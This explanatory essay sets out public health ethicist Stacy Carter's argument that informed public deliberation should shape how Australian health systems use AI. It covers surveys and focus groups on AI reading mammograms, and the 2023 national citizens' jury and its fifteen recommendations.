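# Stacy Carter on public deliberation and the legitimate governance of healthcare AI

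## What Carter argues, and the ideas behind it

Stacy Carter is a public health ethicist at the University of Wollongong in Australia, with a background in public health, applied ethics and social science, according to the university's speaker profile, *Stacy Carter*. Carter is the founding director of the university's Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values (ACHEEV). The centre's mission is to make decisions about contested health issues more inclusive and democratic, according to *Stacy Carter*, a conference profile from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law.

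Healthcare AI is software that does or shapes health care work that people used to do, such as reading scans, predicting risk or writing clinical notes. Carter argues that technical safety and regulatory approval do not settle whether and how health systems should use it, and that informed members of the public should help decide. In February 2023, a letter signed by Carter went to 6,000 Australian households, inviting people to join a panel on the subject. Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024) reproduce the letter in *Supplementary methods and results*. In it, Carter says AI has great potential, lists some worries, and asks how we should use AI to check for diseases "and who should decide?"

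The argument depends on legitimacy, the quality that gives a decision or decision-maker a rightful claim to acceptance, even from people who disagree with the result. Legitimacy is different from public acceptance, which is how far people say they support something or would use it. A health department's decision to introduce a system could have either one without the other.

### Working, selling and justifying

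An AI system raises three separate questions: whether it works, whether a company may sell it, and whether its use is justified to the people it affects. Carter's letter gives the example of software that reads all the medical records in a hospital to find people who might have dementia. Suppose the software is accurate, and a regulator has reviewed the evidence and let the company sell it. The hospital still has to decide whether to run it on patients who came in with a broken hip and never asked about their memory. Somebody also has to decide who tells them, what happens to a person the software flags wrongly, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Better accuracy makes some of these decisions easier, but it doesn't settle any of them.

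Carter, Emma Frost, Farah Magrabi and Yves Saint James Aquino draw much the same distinction for general readers in the University of Wollongong's *Artificial intelligence is already in our hospitals. 5 questions people want answered* (2023). They treat "does the AI work?" as a baseline expectation. They also want everyone who develops or uses AI to routinely ask whether consumers (the usual Australian term for patients and other users of health services) and communities agree that a use is justified. They want people to ask this before managers design AI into health systems, regulators write guidance or clinicians consider buying a tool.

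Regulatory approval is permission to sell a product, which a regulator gives after checking the product's safety and performance. In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including software that counts as a medical device. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) say that the TGA's process for medical devices covers some of what members of the public have asked for, such as an evaluation of the data a developer used to train the system. They place the effects of AI on patients' outcomes, clinicians and health systems outside that process, and write that these should become part of health care's own processes for quality, safety and governance.

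Regulators make a value judgement when they decide how much error is tolerable in a product they approve. But they are judging the product, and much depends on how people then use it. In the University of Wollongong article, Carter and her co-authors cite their own analysis of safety events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration, in which the most serious harms came from how clinicians and consumers used a device rather than from a fault in it. Not all harms are reported to regulators, so the analysis can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a device can pass its checks, work as designed and still be involved in a serious injury.

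The gap exists outside Australia too. *Perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in Japan* reports that the country has more than 20 approved AI products but no clear rules on their use, apart from a ministry's clarification that licensed practitioners remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment.

### What evidence cannot settle

Carter's earlier work was in public health ethics, the study of what is right in measures that target whole populations, where benefits, harms and burdens fall on different people. Carter (2014) recounts in *Health promotion* that the field has grown quickly since about 2000. Most early bioethicists focused on medical technologies and on doctors and their patients.

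*The ethical implications of intervening in bodyweight*, a book chapter by Carter, Kerridge and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two invented cases. The first is Megan, a 15-year-old whose body mass index is in the obese range. She has been unable to lose weight, and her parents are considering clinical help. The second is the population of Megan's state, where 17% of adults and 5% of children are reportedly obese and the health minister is determined to act. A doctor can ask Megan what she wants, and Megan will bear most of the effort or distress of treatment. The minister can't ask each person in the state. A campaign would reach people who hadn't sought it, and it might help some, do nothing for others and leave a few feeling blamed.

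In *Evidence, ethics and values*, Carter, Rychetnik and colleagues (2011) proposed that health promotion, the part of public health that tries to keep people well, should draw on two related systems of reasoning, one about evidence and one about ethics. Each has its own concepts, values and procedures, which they wanted practitioners to make explicit. They used a real mass-media campaign about weight to show the dangers of intervening with too little attention to ethics and evidence.

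The 2014 article, which Carter wrote alone, gives the fullest account of why evidence alone can't settle these decisions. Carter compared four well-known ethical frameworks for public health. All four give priority to outcomes, so a planner should generally prefer the more effective measure, but they also count burdens such as lost privacy, restricted liberty and injustice. A very effective measure may therefore be unjustifiable, for example because it improves the lives of privileged people while disadvantaged people end up worse off. A trial can measure both effects but can't show how much of one is worth how much of the other. Carter held that ethics rarely offers a clear right or wrong answer here, only degrees of justifiability, which depend on the evaluator's moral commitments. Two years earlier, *How to think about health promotion ethics* (Carter, Cribb and Allegrante, 2012) had tied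 those commitments to each person's vision of a good society.

Carter's example was a 2012 decision by the state of Queensland to defund a wide range of preventive programmes, including some for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, prison inmates and homeless young people. The state said it would keep only "front-line" services, meaning acute care in hospitals. Many in the field were tempted to blame a lack of evidence for the programmes. Carter accepted that this might be partly true, but pointed out that governments still support plenty of acute care for which the evidence is incomplete. One reason is a widely shared value called the rule of rescue, which holds that we should not abandon an identifiable person in extreme need. Carter concluded that a robust evidence base "is not sufficient for the justification of public policy".

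This reasoning also applies to screening software, since a screening programme is a measure for a population. It fits less neatly with a tool that one doctor uses with one patient, where the patient's consent, which is central to ordinary medical ethics, might seem to be enough. But Carter and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that new technologies can also pose risks to society, such as deeper inequality and disruption of the workforce, and no patient can consent to those on everybody else's behalf. Carter had been more concrete in the letter to households, writing that AI often works well for people who already get a lot of health care and fails those who miss out, and that health workers tend to forget how to do a task when AI takes it over.

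If the answer depends on moral commitments, someone has to decide whose commitments count. Carter's 2014 answer was to include citizens, partly because the theorists and practitioners whose work Carter reviewed all thought due process was morally important, even though they disagreed about what health is and what the state owes people. Carter drew on the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin, who set four conditions for a just public decision. The reasons for it must be transparent, those with a stake must be able to agree that the reasons are relevant, new evidence or arguments must be able to change the decision, and someone must enforce these conditions. Carter also had a practical worry, asking why citizens would object to a government shutting down a policy they had no part in creating.

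### Why deliberation, and why rigour

Deliberative democracy is the view that the informed, considered judgements of citizens who have reasoned together should guide policy. Its most popular method in health research is the citizens' jury, or community jury, in which a small, diverse group of citizens learns about a policy question, discusses it and makes reasoned recommendations. A jury is one kind of mini-public, a group that reflects the diversity of a population and deliberates on its behalf. Organisers typically pick the members by sortition, a lottery adjusted so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education.

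Thirty people would be far too few for a survey, but Carter and colleagues explain in their appendix that the logic of the sample is political, not epidemiological. Everyone who will live under a policy should have an equal opportunity to take part, and the group should then include as much of the community's diversity as possible. The underlying principle, as Carter put it at a Melbourne conference, is that "people should have a say in the policies that affect them" (reported in Pulse+IT's *AI.Care 2023*, 2023). In the University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?*, Carter distinguishes this kind of deliberation from ordinary opinion research because jurors learn, talk to each other and may change their minds, and they look for recommendations that would be best for all Australians.

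Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), with Carter as the senior co-author, link rigour to legitimacy in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*. Deliberative democrats present a jury's output as what the wider public would recommend if it could learn about the issue and deliberate on it. Nobody can check this claim directly, because the wider public never does so, but people can check the jury's process. If the jurors heard one-sided evidence, or two members dominated the discussion, the result does not represent the participants' considered views and is hardly deliberative. A jury made up only of retired professionals does not represent the broader public, so its result is hardly democratic. Each defect weakens the inference from what the jury recommended to what the public would recommend. This is why deliberative democrats hold that a more rigorous process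 gives a more legitimate outcome, and why Frost and colleagues went on to build a checklist for judging juries.

They concede that no real process reaches the ideal, and treat it as a standard to work towards. On this account, legitimacy comes in degrees. That seems right, but it leaves a decision-maker without a threshold. A health minister with a fairly good jury report would know to give it more weight than a poor one, but not how much more.

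Some political theorists doubt the value of public deliberation. They argue that many people lack the understanding that complex policy demands, and that politicised media and poor access to accurate information make this worse. Deliberative democrats reply that people can make informed and rational judgements if they have good information and time to learn. That is an empirical claim, and it has to be shown to hold for each jury. In *Which public and why deliberate?*, Degeling, Carter and Rychetnik (2015) reviewed 62 deliberative events in public health and health policy, published between 1996 and 2013. They warned against assuming that merely bringing a group of citizens together will produce democratic legitimacy. They also listed the common criticism that a sponsor may use the process to lend legitimacy to a policy it has already chosen.

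### The argument in steps

Carter's argument is spread over more than a decade of papers, most of them co-authored. No single paper contains every step, so this section assembles the argument from them.

1. Bringing AI into health care affects a population as well as individual patients, and its benefits, harms and burdens fall on different people.
2. Evidence can show how large the benefits and harms are. Which trade between them is acceptable depends on what people value, and people differ about that.
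3. Regulatory approval deals with the safety and performance of a product. It leaves open much of how, where and for whom a health service should use the product, and whether it should use it at all.
4. The traditional governance of new technologies does not fill the gap, because it has three faults. It is slow, while technologies develop and spread ever faster. It concentrates on risks to individuals and neglects risks to society. And it excludes many of the people affected, including those who use the technology and the communities around them.
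5. The public should therefore take part. Participation gives policies that reflect the views and interests of diverse people. It recognises members of the public as knowers, with something to contribute to questions of value. And it respects them as people who deserve input into the rules that protect and govern them.
6. For their input to carry weight as the public's considered view, it should come from a diverse group who have had good information and time to reason together.
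7. A rigorous deliberative process meets that description, so its recommendations have a legitimate claim to shape how governments and health services use AI.

Carter and colleagues diagnosed the three faults in 2024, drawing on earlier work on the governance of emerging technologies. The three reasons for participation come from Frost and colleagues. Carter and colleagues call for new approaches that complement existing governance, so they are not proposing to abolish the TGA or let a jury overrule it.

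The step about slowness supports Carter's conclusion the least, because a jury takes months to plan and recruit, and a faster regulator would be the more obvious remedy. The exclusion of affected people supports it far more, since only some form of participation can correct that.

The reasons for participation also favour somewhat different methods. A well-designed survey might capture diverse interests, perhaps better than a jury could. Recognition and respect seem to require that people take part in person, but a jury offers this to only about thirty people, and everyone else gets at most a chance in a lottery. Carter acknowledged this limitation in her principle, as Pulse+IT reported it, that "everyone should have an equal chance to have a say". It is debatable whether an equal chance is enough to show respect to those who were not selected.

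Carter asks in the letter who should decide, but the appendix describes a jury's output as a direct input to policymaking, which a minister can set aside. This advisory role is normal for the field. Of the 62 events that Degeling and colleagues reviewed, 28 had formal links to a policy process and just one had the stated purpose of producing a binding decision. The steps therefore support only the modest conclusion that a good jury's recommendations deserve a serious answer from those in power.

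### The objection from factual questions

*Maintaining the Divide*, a paper in the journal Bioethics, raises a fundamental objection to this. It argues against proceduralism, the view that when people disagree about values, a fair procedure is what makes a decision legitimate. The author accepts that choices about pandemics, climate change and AI involve many such disagreements. But these choices also involve descriptive questions, about matters of fact, and the answers to those have to meet a different standard of justification. For example, a fair vote on whether a drug works is not evidence of whether it does. The author concludes that the public should have a central role in normative decisions, about what we ought to do, but that policymakers should largely exclude it from factual inquiries. The paper criticizes proceduralism in general and does not mention Carter by name.

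Citizens' juries generally ask lay people to weigh evidence that experts provide. Carter's argument would be weaker if jurors had to settle the facts themselves. In every jury that Degeling and colleagues reviewed, experts and other stakeholders could give evidence and answer questions, but had no determining vote. Frost and colleagues also want subject experts involved in the design, to make sure that what jurors hear is accurate and relevant. *Influencing health policy through public deliberation* (Degeling, Rychetnik and colleagues, 2017), which Carter also co-authored, recommends juries for health problems that call for both community values and scientific evidence. A critic who agrees that the public should have the central role on questions of value has accepted most of what Carter's argument requires.

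The distinction between fact and value answers most of the objection, but not all of it, because the two are hard to keep apart in practice. Just over a third of the researchers in the 2015 review asked participants to judge the validity or relevance of technical evidence. In 2023, Carter's own jurors favoured open source software partly because, they said, it is highly secure when people implement it properly. That is a claim about software engineering, and a jury's agreement does not make it any truer. The objection has force against recommendations of this kind, and a government would be right to check the factual premise before acting on one.

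Degeling and colleagues hold that deliberation is particularly useful for what they call hybrid issues, in which technical and normative questions are deeply interwoven. For example, whether an AI system performs "as well as" a doctor depends partly on a value judgement. If the system misses fewer cancers than the doctor but raises more false alarms, someone has to decide how many extra false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer before anyone can say which performs better. Statisticians have no special authority over that decision. If policymakers sent the whole question to experts because it looks factual, they would hand over the value judgement too.

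Someone has to sort the questions, and in a jury the organisers do much of that work by writing the question and picking the experts. Jurors rarely have a say in either. Of the 62 events in the 2015 review, seven let participants frame the question or influence the study's aims, and two let them choose the expert witnesses.

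## From breast screening to public opinion, 2019 to 2023

Carter applied this reasoning to AI in breast cancer screening, in which a public programme invites healthy women to have mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and calls some back for more tests. In *The ethical, legal and social implications of using artificial intelligence systems*, which went online in October 2019, Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2020) examined what could go wrong if software took over some of the work. The six authors included a philosopher, a lawyer and a clinician from a screening service.

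Carter and colleagues rejected the common claim that AI is value neutral. Anyone who builds a system to read mammograms has to balance false negatives, where the system misses a cancer, against false positives, where it flags a healthy woman. The system may also work better on some kinds of breast tissue, or for some social groups. Screening programmes made choices like these before AI, for example when they set the cut-off for calling a woman back. But modern systems find their own patterns in the training data, which makes it harder to see what balance a developer has struck. Carter and colleagues wanted health services to make developers state that balance, and thought there was a case for banning systems that nobody can explain.

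They also objected to how researchers were testing the software. Most studies compared its accuracy with a radiologist's, and few followed patients to see whether their health improved. Health services had made the same mistake with earlier screening tests, adopting them because they detected disease and only slowly recognising the extent of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Software that learns from today's diagnoses will learn to find those cancers too, since doctors generally can't tell them apart from harmful ones. The accuracy figures were also unreliable. In one review they ranged from 69.2% to 97.8%. Cancers made up more than a quarter of the mammograms in the datasets, whereas screening finds cancer in only 0.5% to 0.8% of the women who attend.

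They argued that medical research already under-represents disadvantaged groups, so AI will reinforce this bias unless people deliberately counter it. On data ownership, they cited the Italian government, which had given IBM Watson the anonymised health records of all 61 million Italians without asking for their consent. They asked what the public should get in return for such valuable data. Responsibility was harder still, because if only software reads a woman's mammogram and she gets the all-clear through a website, it isn't clear whether she is anybody's patient or who is responsible for a missed cancer.

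The paper is less detailed on who should decide. Carter and colleagues wanted governments, regulators and professional groups to have a strong role, and clinicians and patients to help develop the systems. They also called for detailed public discussion of which options are acceptable, "rather than simply accepting what is offered". They wanted the checks done early because AI may be difficult to remove once health systems depend on it. They didn't say how to hold the public discussion or how much it should influence decisions.

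### An invented example

Better accuracy data would not remove the need for that discussion. To take an invented example, suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. The programme can run its software at either of two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 51 | 54 |
| Cancers missed | 9 | 6 |
| Healthy women recalled | 398 | 696 |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer | 11% | 7% |

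Setting B finds 3 more cancers than setting A and recalls 298 more healthy women, which is about 99 extra false alarms for each extra cancer. A flawless accuracy study would produce these numbers, but whether the 3 cancers justify the 298 false alarms is a judgement about how bad each error is. A makes fewer errors in total, 407 against 702, but a simple count treats a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm, which few people believe. On these numbers, B is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than about 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better for anyone who puts the figure lower.

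Outcome data would help. A trial might show that one of the three extra cancers was harmless, or that most false alarms end within a week, but the trade-off would remain. Popic, Marinovich and colleagues (2025), in *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, report that women of screening age debated which of the two errors was worse, and that fear of both influenced their choices.

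### A national survey

Little was known in 2019 about what the public thought of healthcare AI, and Carter's team was already working on an Australian study. This became AVA-AI (Australian Values and Attitudes on AI), a national survey from March 2020. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (Isbanner, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022), which Carter co-authored, reports the main results.

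The survey used two samples, the first from an online panel. Such panels are a cheap way to reach many people, but their members have volunteered and may differ from everyone else. The team therefore put some of the same questions to a second sample, drawn from a survey that recruits randomly, and used the comparison to weight the panel's answers. After weighting, there were 1,950 responses from the panel and 2,498 from the second sample.

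An estimated 60.3% of Australians supported the development of AI in general, and 13.4% opposed it. Support was much lower for three health care scenarios, each describing a benefit and a drawback. It was 42.3% for a system that gave patients different care depending on whether they shared their health records, 29.1% for a hospital system whose recommendations doctors could not explain, and 27% for one that would cause doctors to lose some of their skills. The last of these was opposed by 48.3%.

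The wording probably explains much of the drop. Isbanner and colleagues compare their results with a Monash University survey from about the same time, in which more than 75% of respondents supported using AI in health. The Monash questions were worded optimistically and mentioned no drawbacks. A health minister could therefore quote either 75% or 27% from a reputable survey, depending on which policy the minister wanted to defend.

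Respondents also rated how important seven features would be in a machine that read a medical test, made a diagnosis and recommended treatment. Accuracy came first, followed by human contact and knowing who is responsible, then explanation, fairness and speed. Reducing costs came last, but people still rated it as fairly important. In a final question, 52% leaned towards more human contact and discretion in services, 20.3% leaned towards more speed, convenience and accuracy, and 27.7% chose the midpoint. Isbanner and colleagues write in their abstract that four in five Australians preferred human contact and discretion, but that is true only if everyone who chose the midpoint is included.

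### What people said in groups

A survey of this kind gives little idea of people's reasons. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) studied those reasons through eight online dialogue groups, which are focus groups that discuss what should or shouldn't happen. In June 2022, the 47 participants discussed AI in general, then AI in health care, and watched a video about a symptom-checking app.

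Most people supported healthcare AI on certain conditions, which the researchers sorted into five groups. AI should fix real problems in the health system and benefit patients, for example in country towns where people rarely see a doctor. There should be controls to prevent harm. AI should give patients more information about their own health. It should not make decisions about a person's health, and it should not replace contact with a doctor.

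Members also answered polls on their level of support. By the end, several had moved towards "somewhat support", some from a more favourable position and some from a less favourable one. People who chose that answer usually meant that their support depended on how the AI was used, though in a survey it looks like mild enthusiasm.

A serious weakness is that 89% of the members had degrees, compared with 36% of Australians aged 15 to 74. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, a study of clients of Victoria's screening programme, cites research from several countries that found more educated women more favourable to AI in screening. The groups may therefore have been too positive. However, an earlier analysis of the AVA-AI data, which Frost and colleagues used to design the groups, found that socioeconomic advantage did not independently predict support.

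### Women's views on AI and mammograms

Two further rounds of groups discussed only breast screening. Carter, Carolan and colleagues (2023), in *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms*, brought together 50 women aged 50 to 74 in eight online groups between June and August 2021, including two groups for women who had had breast cancer. The women were positive about AI but insisted that human experts stay central and that the software be excellent before anyone relied on it. Many said it had to do better than the existing service, and some wanted five, ten or even twenty years of testing first.

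Each of the 50 women then chose, from nine statements, the two that women would care about most and the two they would care about least. Accuracy was among the "most" choices of 35 women. Value for money was among the "least" choices of 39, and being told how the AI works was among those of 29. That last result seems to conflict with the idea of banning AI that nobody can explain. But in AVA-AI, more people opposed than supported systems that doctors couldn't explain, so perhaps patients want their doctors to understand the software and don't much want the explanation themselves.

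The votes are a poor guide to the women's views without the discussion around them. Ten women put "AI should work equally well for all women" among the things women would care about least, but some did so because they thought it should be a given, not because they didn't mind bias. The researchers also didn't tell the women about overdiagnosis, because screening and AI were already a lot to explain in two hours. That is a large gap, because overdiagnosis is one of the main harms of screening and Carter and colleagues had emphasised it in 2019.

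For the second round, in late 2022, the team gave participants more time to learn. Carter, Popic and colleagues (2024), in *Women’s views on using artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe how 40 women watched three short videos over six days, asked the researchers questions and then met in eight groups for 90 minutes. Much as before, the women wanted humans to keep control and good evidence of accuracy. They also wanted time to get used to the idea and adequate reasons for the change. The researchers had told them that AI might ease a shortage of radiologists, but some suspected the real motive was to cut costs, and others asked why the government didn't train more radiologists.

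Popic and colleagues asked the same 40 women how a programme should use the software. In Australia's public programme, BreastScreen, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The women rejected AI working alone, but they split over three other options: software that advises both radiologists, software that replaces one of them, and software that sorts the images so that radiologists see only the riskier ones. They all wanted human control, which for some meant that a person had to look at every image, while others were happy for radiologists to concentrate on the difficult cases. Evidence on accuracy mostly influenced women who were already open to an option for other reasons.

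Such views may not hold in other countries. In *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026), most of the screening-age women who took part wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any help from AI.

### Why the studies pointed towards deliberation

The team had collected all the Australian data by October 2022, before it sent out invitations to the citizens' jury, although most of the papers came out later. The results suggest that another opinion survey would not have helped policymakers much. If most people say "yes, but", a percentage leaves out their conditions, which policymakers need to know. It also can't show what people would give up when those conditions conflict, as they did when women had to choose between keeping two human readers and relieving the shortage of radiologists.

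People also wanted controls on AI but felt unqualified to say what the controls should be. Members of the 2022 dialogue groups who had worked with computers could be specific, asking for stricter rules on data storage and more openness about training data. The others spoke of "parameters" and of creating a monster. They were probably vague because they had two hours at most and the researchers told them nothing about possible regulations. Nearly all of them had degrees, so a lack of formal education can't be the reason. Frost and colleagues contrast the groups with the citizens' jury, which had far more time to learn and did recommend particular safeguards.

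Views also changed when people learned more. Support fell in AVA-AI when the questions mentioned drawbacks, moved towards the middle in the 2022 dialogue groups, and rose in both rounds of groups on breast screening. If a few minutes of information can change an opinion, people's first answers are weak evidence of what they would want on reflection.

Informing people before asking their views also gives a lot of power to whoever supplies the information. In the 2021 groups, women repeated claims from the introductory video, such as that AI doesn't get bored or tired. No comparison group saw a different video, so nobody can tell how much of the rise in support came from understanding and how much from persuasion. The team later made its 2022 videos public, which at least lets critics check them for slant. The studies make a good case that people need information and time before they are asked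 for a verdict, but they don't show that the verdict will then be sound.

### Acceptance is not legitimacy

Even if BreastScreen met every condition the women had set, and nearly all of them accepted the software, the programme might still not have a rightful claim to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask what entitles the people who control automated decision systems to hold power over others. They complain that many researchers instead study whether the public believes the power is legitimate. The public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because companies often keep the workings secret and people stop questioning what they use every day.

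They also deny that good performance makes power legitimate. Being a far better investor than a friend doesn't entitle someone to run the friend's finances. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how people use power, not who should have it. Most of the conditions that Australians set in these studies also concern how power is used, and a health service could meet nearly all of them without giving the public any say.

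Carter's work doesn't always distinguish acceptance from legitimacy. In the 2024 paper, Carter and colleagues criticise researchers who would use their findings to manipulate people into accepting AI, and say that studies should not aim to "make people trust" it. This makes sense only if acceptance is not the goal. Yet they also write that women are more likely to see AI as "legitimate and acceptable" if services take the right measures, which is a prediction about what women will believe. Isbanner and colleagues say that policymakers need evidence of what Australians find acceptable "to ensure that their decision-making is legitimate". They probably meant that a government can't respect people's values without knowing what they are, so such evidence is necessary for a legitimate decision but not enough for one. That position is reasonable, but it would have been better to state it explicitly,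 because their wording, taken literally, implies that an opinion survey is enough to make a decision legitimate.

Acceptance still matters for practical reasons. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Pearce, Carter and colleagues warn that if AI deters women from attending, lower attendance may offset any gain from better reading of mammograms. Participation in BreastScreen is already relatively low.

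Women in the 2021 groups generally trusted BreastScreen and health professionals to introduce AI only when it was safe and effective. This complicates Carter's case for public deliberation, because if people are content to leave the decision to a public service, it is less obvious why they need a say in it. Stone and Mittelstadt would reply that trust in a familiar institution can hide its lack of entitlement to decide. The women's trust was also conditional, since they expected the service to wait for strong evidence.

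But Stone and Mittelstadt's remedy differs from Carter's. They doubt that individual consent can make high-stakes systems legitimate, because people often can't understand or avoid them. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the rules. Elected legislatures and the regulators they set up would make those rules, and experts would handle technical details. A citizens' jury only advises, so it could not authorise anything in this sense.

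## The national citizens' jury of 2023

In March and April 2023, Carter's team brought 30 Australians together for 18 days to recommend how the country should use healthcare AI. The jurors spent at least six hours on the subject online, and most spent far more, before meeting in Sydney for about 18 hours. People in the team's earlier studies had spent a few hours on it at most.

The researchers asked the jurors, "Under what circumstances, if any, should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health systems ..." The words "if any" left the jurors free to reject AI altogether. The question covered only detection and diagnosis because the grant that funded the jury did, according to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. The researchers also asked the jurors to consider which issues, benefits and harms mattered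 most, and how to respond to biased systems and unfair outcomes.

Carter's centre had run many juries before, usually with half as many people or fewer, over two or three days. Those jurors typically chose from a list of options and gave their reasons. In the appendix to their 2024 paper, Carter and colleagues explain that this time they wanted to follow best practice outside health research more closely, so they asked the jurors to write their recommendations from scratch.

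### Choosing the jurors

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that recruits for such events, picked 6,000 households at random from the national postal database and sent them Carter's letter. One adult from each household could apply. The organisers excluded people who worked on AI, people in clinical jobs and anyone who couldn't take part in a group discussion in English. They received 109 eligible replies, a response rate of 1.8%.

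An algorithm then selected 31 people by lottery, so that the group roughly matched the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. Two dropped out and one replacement joined, leaving 30. They came from every state and territory, and ten lived outside the major cities. Eleven (37%) had a university degree, a share much closer to that of the general population than the 89% in the team's 2022 dialogue groups.

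Each juror received $415 for the online part and $600 for the weekend in Sydney, a total of $1,015. The team also paid for travel, hotels and meals, lent computers to people who needed them and taught some jurors to use Zoom. Without this help, the jury would probably have lost people with low incomes or little computer experience, whom the lottery was supposed to include.

### Fifteen days online

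The jurors first received a booklet with four examples of AI, each with a list of possible benefits and problems. Sybil estimates a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single scan, without a radiologist. IDx-DR photographs the eyes of people with diabetes and looks for damage that can cause blindness. Canary, a phone app, listens to 20 seconds of speech and scores the speaker's risk of a mental health condition. Its maker claimed it was more accurate than existing screening methods, but warned users not to rely on it for a diagnosis. The fourth example was CogStack, which can search medical records for signs of dementia.

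Four experts, who later co-authored the paper, each recorded a video of 10 to 15 minutes. Farah Magrabi, who studies the safety of digital health systems, explained what AI is. The epidemiologist Katy Bell covered screening, diagnosis and medical evidence. Ian Scott, a hospital physician, presented the benefits of healthcare AI, and the philosopher Wendy Rogers presented the harms. Each expert checked drafts of the other three videos. Jurors discussed the videos on a message board and in three online meetings, where they also practised asking critical questions and learned about common biases in thinking.

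The published list of the jurors' questions has 111 entries. One juror asked whether software that only advises a doctor could become "de facto autonomous" once the doctor came to trust it. Another pointed out that however good the software was, rural patients would still have to travel hundreds of kilometres to a scanner. Jurors also asked whether patients could opt out, who could take a bad system off the market, and whether someone with all the signs of a disease could choose not to know. The experts answered online, and the researchers looked for further material where jurors still saw gaps. Carter and colleagues admit that the number of questions overwhelmed both the team and the experts.

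### Three days in Sydney

Two jurors were too ill to travel, so 28 took part in the final deliberations from 31 March to 2 April. Carter led the facilitation. On the Friday, the jurors put their remaining questions to the experts in person. On the Saturday, they discussed benefits, harms and fairness in small groups and listed questions that might need a recommendation. The researchers sorted the list into draft categories, which the jurors revised.

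Jurors chose which category to work on and drafted recommendations in their own words, in groups of four to seven. Each group read its draft to the full jury, took comments, rewrote it and put it to a vote. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 of the 28 jurors, so any five could block it. This gave the drafters a strong reason to find wording that almost everybody could accept, which may be partly why some of the recommendations are so broad.

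Observers from organisations with a professional interest, including the college that trains and certifies radiologists, attended under an agreement meant to limit their influence. On the Sunday, jurors presented the results to them.

### The fifteen recommendations

Carter and colleagues published the recommendations as the jurors wrote them, with a few clarifying words in brackets. Thirteen were unanimous. The last column below gives an assessment of whether a regulator such as the TGA could carry out each recommendation by controlling which products companies may sell.

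| Category | What the jurors recommended | Could a device regulator do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and framework | 1. A charter for AI in the health system | No |
| | 2. An independent body to manage the charter | No |
| Benefits and harms | 3. Continual evaluation to ensure that benefits outweigh harms | Partly |
| Fairness and bias | 4. Access to healthcare AI as a right of all Australians | No |
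| Patient rights and choice | 5. A guideline on patients' rights | No |
| Clinical governance and training | 6. Staff training before clinical use | No |
| | 7. Clear directions from professional bodies | No |
| | 8. Mandatory monitoring, auditing and reporting | Partly |
| Technical standards | 9. Disclosure of a system's purpose, efficacy, training data and flaws | Yes |
| | 10. Performance at least equal to current care | Yes, at approval |
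| Data | 11. Training data that reflect Australia's diversity | Partly |
| Open source | 12. Free and open source software where possible | No |
| Evaluation | 13. Independent assessment of research, preferably with Australian data | Partly |
| | 14. Research that reflects real clinical practice | Partly |
| Education | 15. A fully funded community education programme | No |

A regulator can refuse to approve a product until its maker discloses the training data or runs a better study, but it can't train a hospital's nurses or keep a radiologist available for patients who refuse AI. Eight of the 15 recommendations, including the two about the charter, are therefore outside its role.

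### The charter

The jurors wanted the charter to cover under-represented groups, including Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and people in rural and remote areas. It also had to cover the environment, national security and sovereignty, ethics and human rights. They expected the technology to change and wanted the charter to be able to respond.

The body in charge would include all the groups with a stake in healthcare AI, under a chair independent of both the health system and investors. The jurors wanted an independent chair partly to balance the "vested interests of board members". They seem to have assumed that a representative board would include people with something to gain, and to have relied on the chair to keep them in check.

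Carter and colleagues call this recommendation the most fundamental part of the jury's advice and consider it more ambitious than a code of conduct. They cite the European Union's AI Act as a precedent for rules written specifically for AI. The jurors described a "decision-making body" but didn't say what powers it should have, and the only task they gave it was to manage the charter. It would be a second regulator if it could stop a hospital from using a system, but hospitals could ignore it if it could only publish advice. A government would have to decide on the body's powers before acting on the recommendation.

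### Access, choice and education

The jurors recommended that access to AI in health care be "the universal right of all Australians". They worried that some groups would miss out on the benefits and that some would suffer the harms. Two jurors objected, concerned that the right would extend to people who were neither citizens nor residents.

The guideline on patients' rights would let people accept AI, refuse it or learn about the alternatives. Jurors wanted staff to explain procedures in simple language and to respect each patient's beliefs and culture. A right to refuse is only useful if the health service keeps an alternative. A woman can refuse to have software read her mammogram if there are enough radiologists to read it instead, but if the service has cut their number, refusing may mean a long wait. When software searches a whole hospital's records, patients may not know there is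 anything to refuse. The jurors didn't say who should pay to keep the alternatives available.

The jurors hoped that community education would reduce fear of AI. They also wanted people to know enough to hold regulators to account and to report organisations that break the rules. They said the programme should fit the needs of different ages, genders and ethnic groups, and mentioned teaching children at school.

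### Checks before and after approval

The jurors said that to be approved, a system must perform "equal to or better than current standard health care practice", and that it should be re-evaluated regularly afterwards. Many women in the 2021 breast screening groups were stricter and wanted AI to outperform the existing service. The jurors' standard leaves open what counts as current practice. In a city, software that checks the eyes of people with diabetes would be compared with specialists, but in a remote community many people never get the check at all. A system slightly worse than a specialist would fail the test in the city but could still save some people's sight in the remote community, where a single national standard based on specialists would prevent its use.

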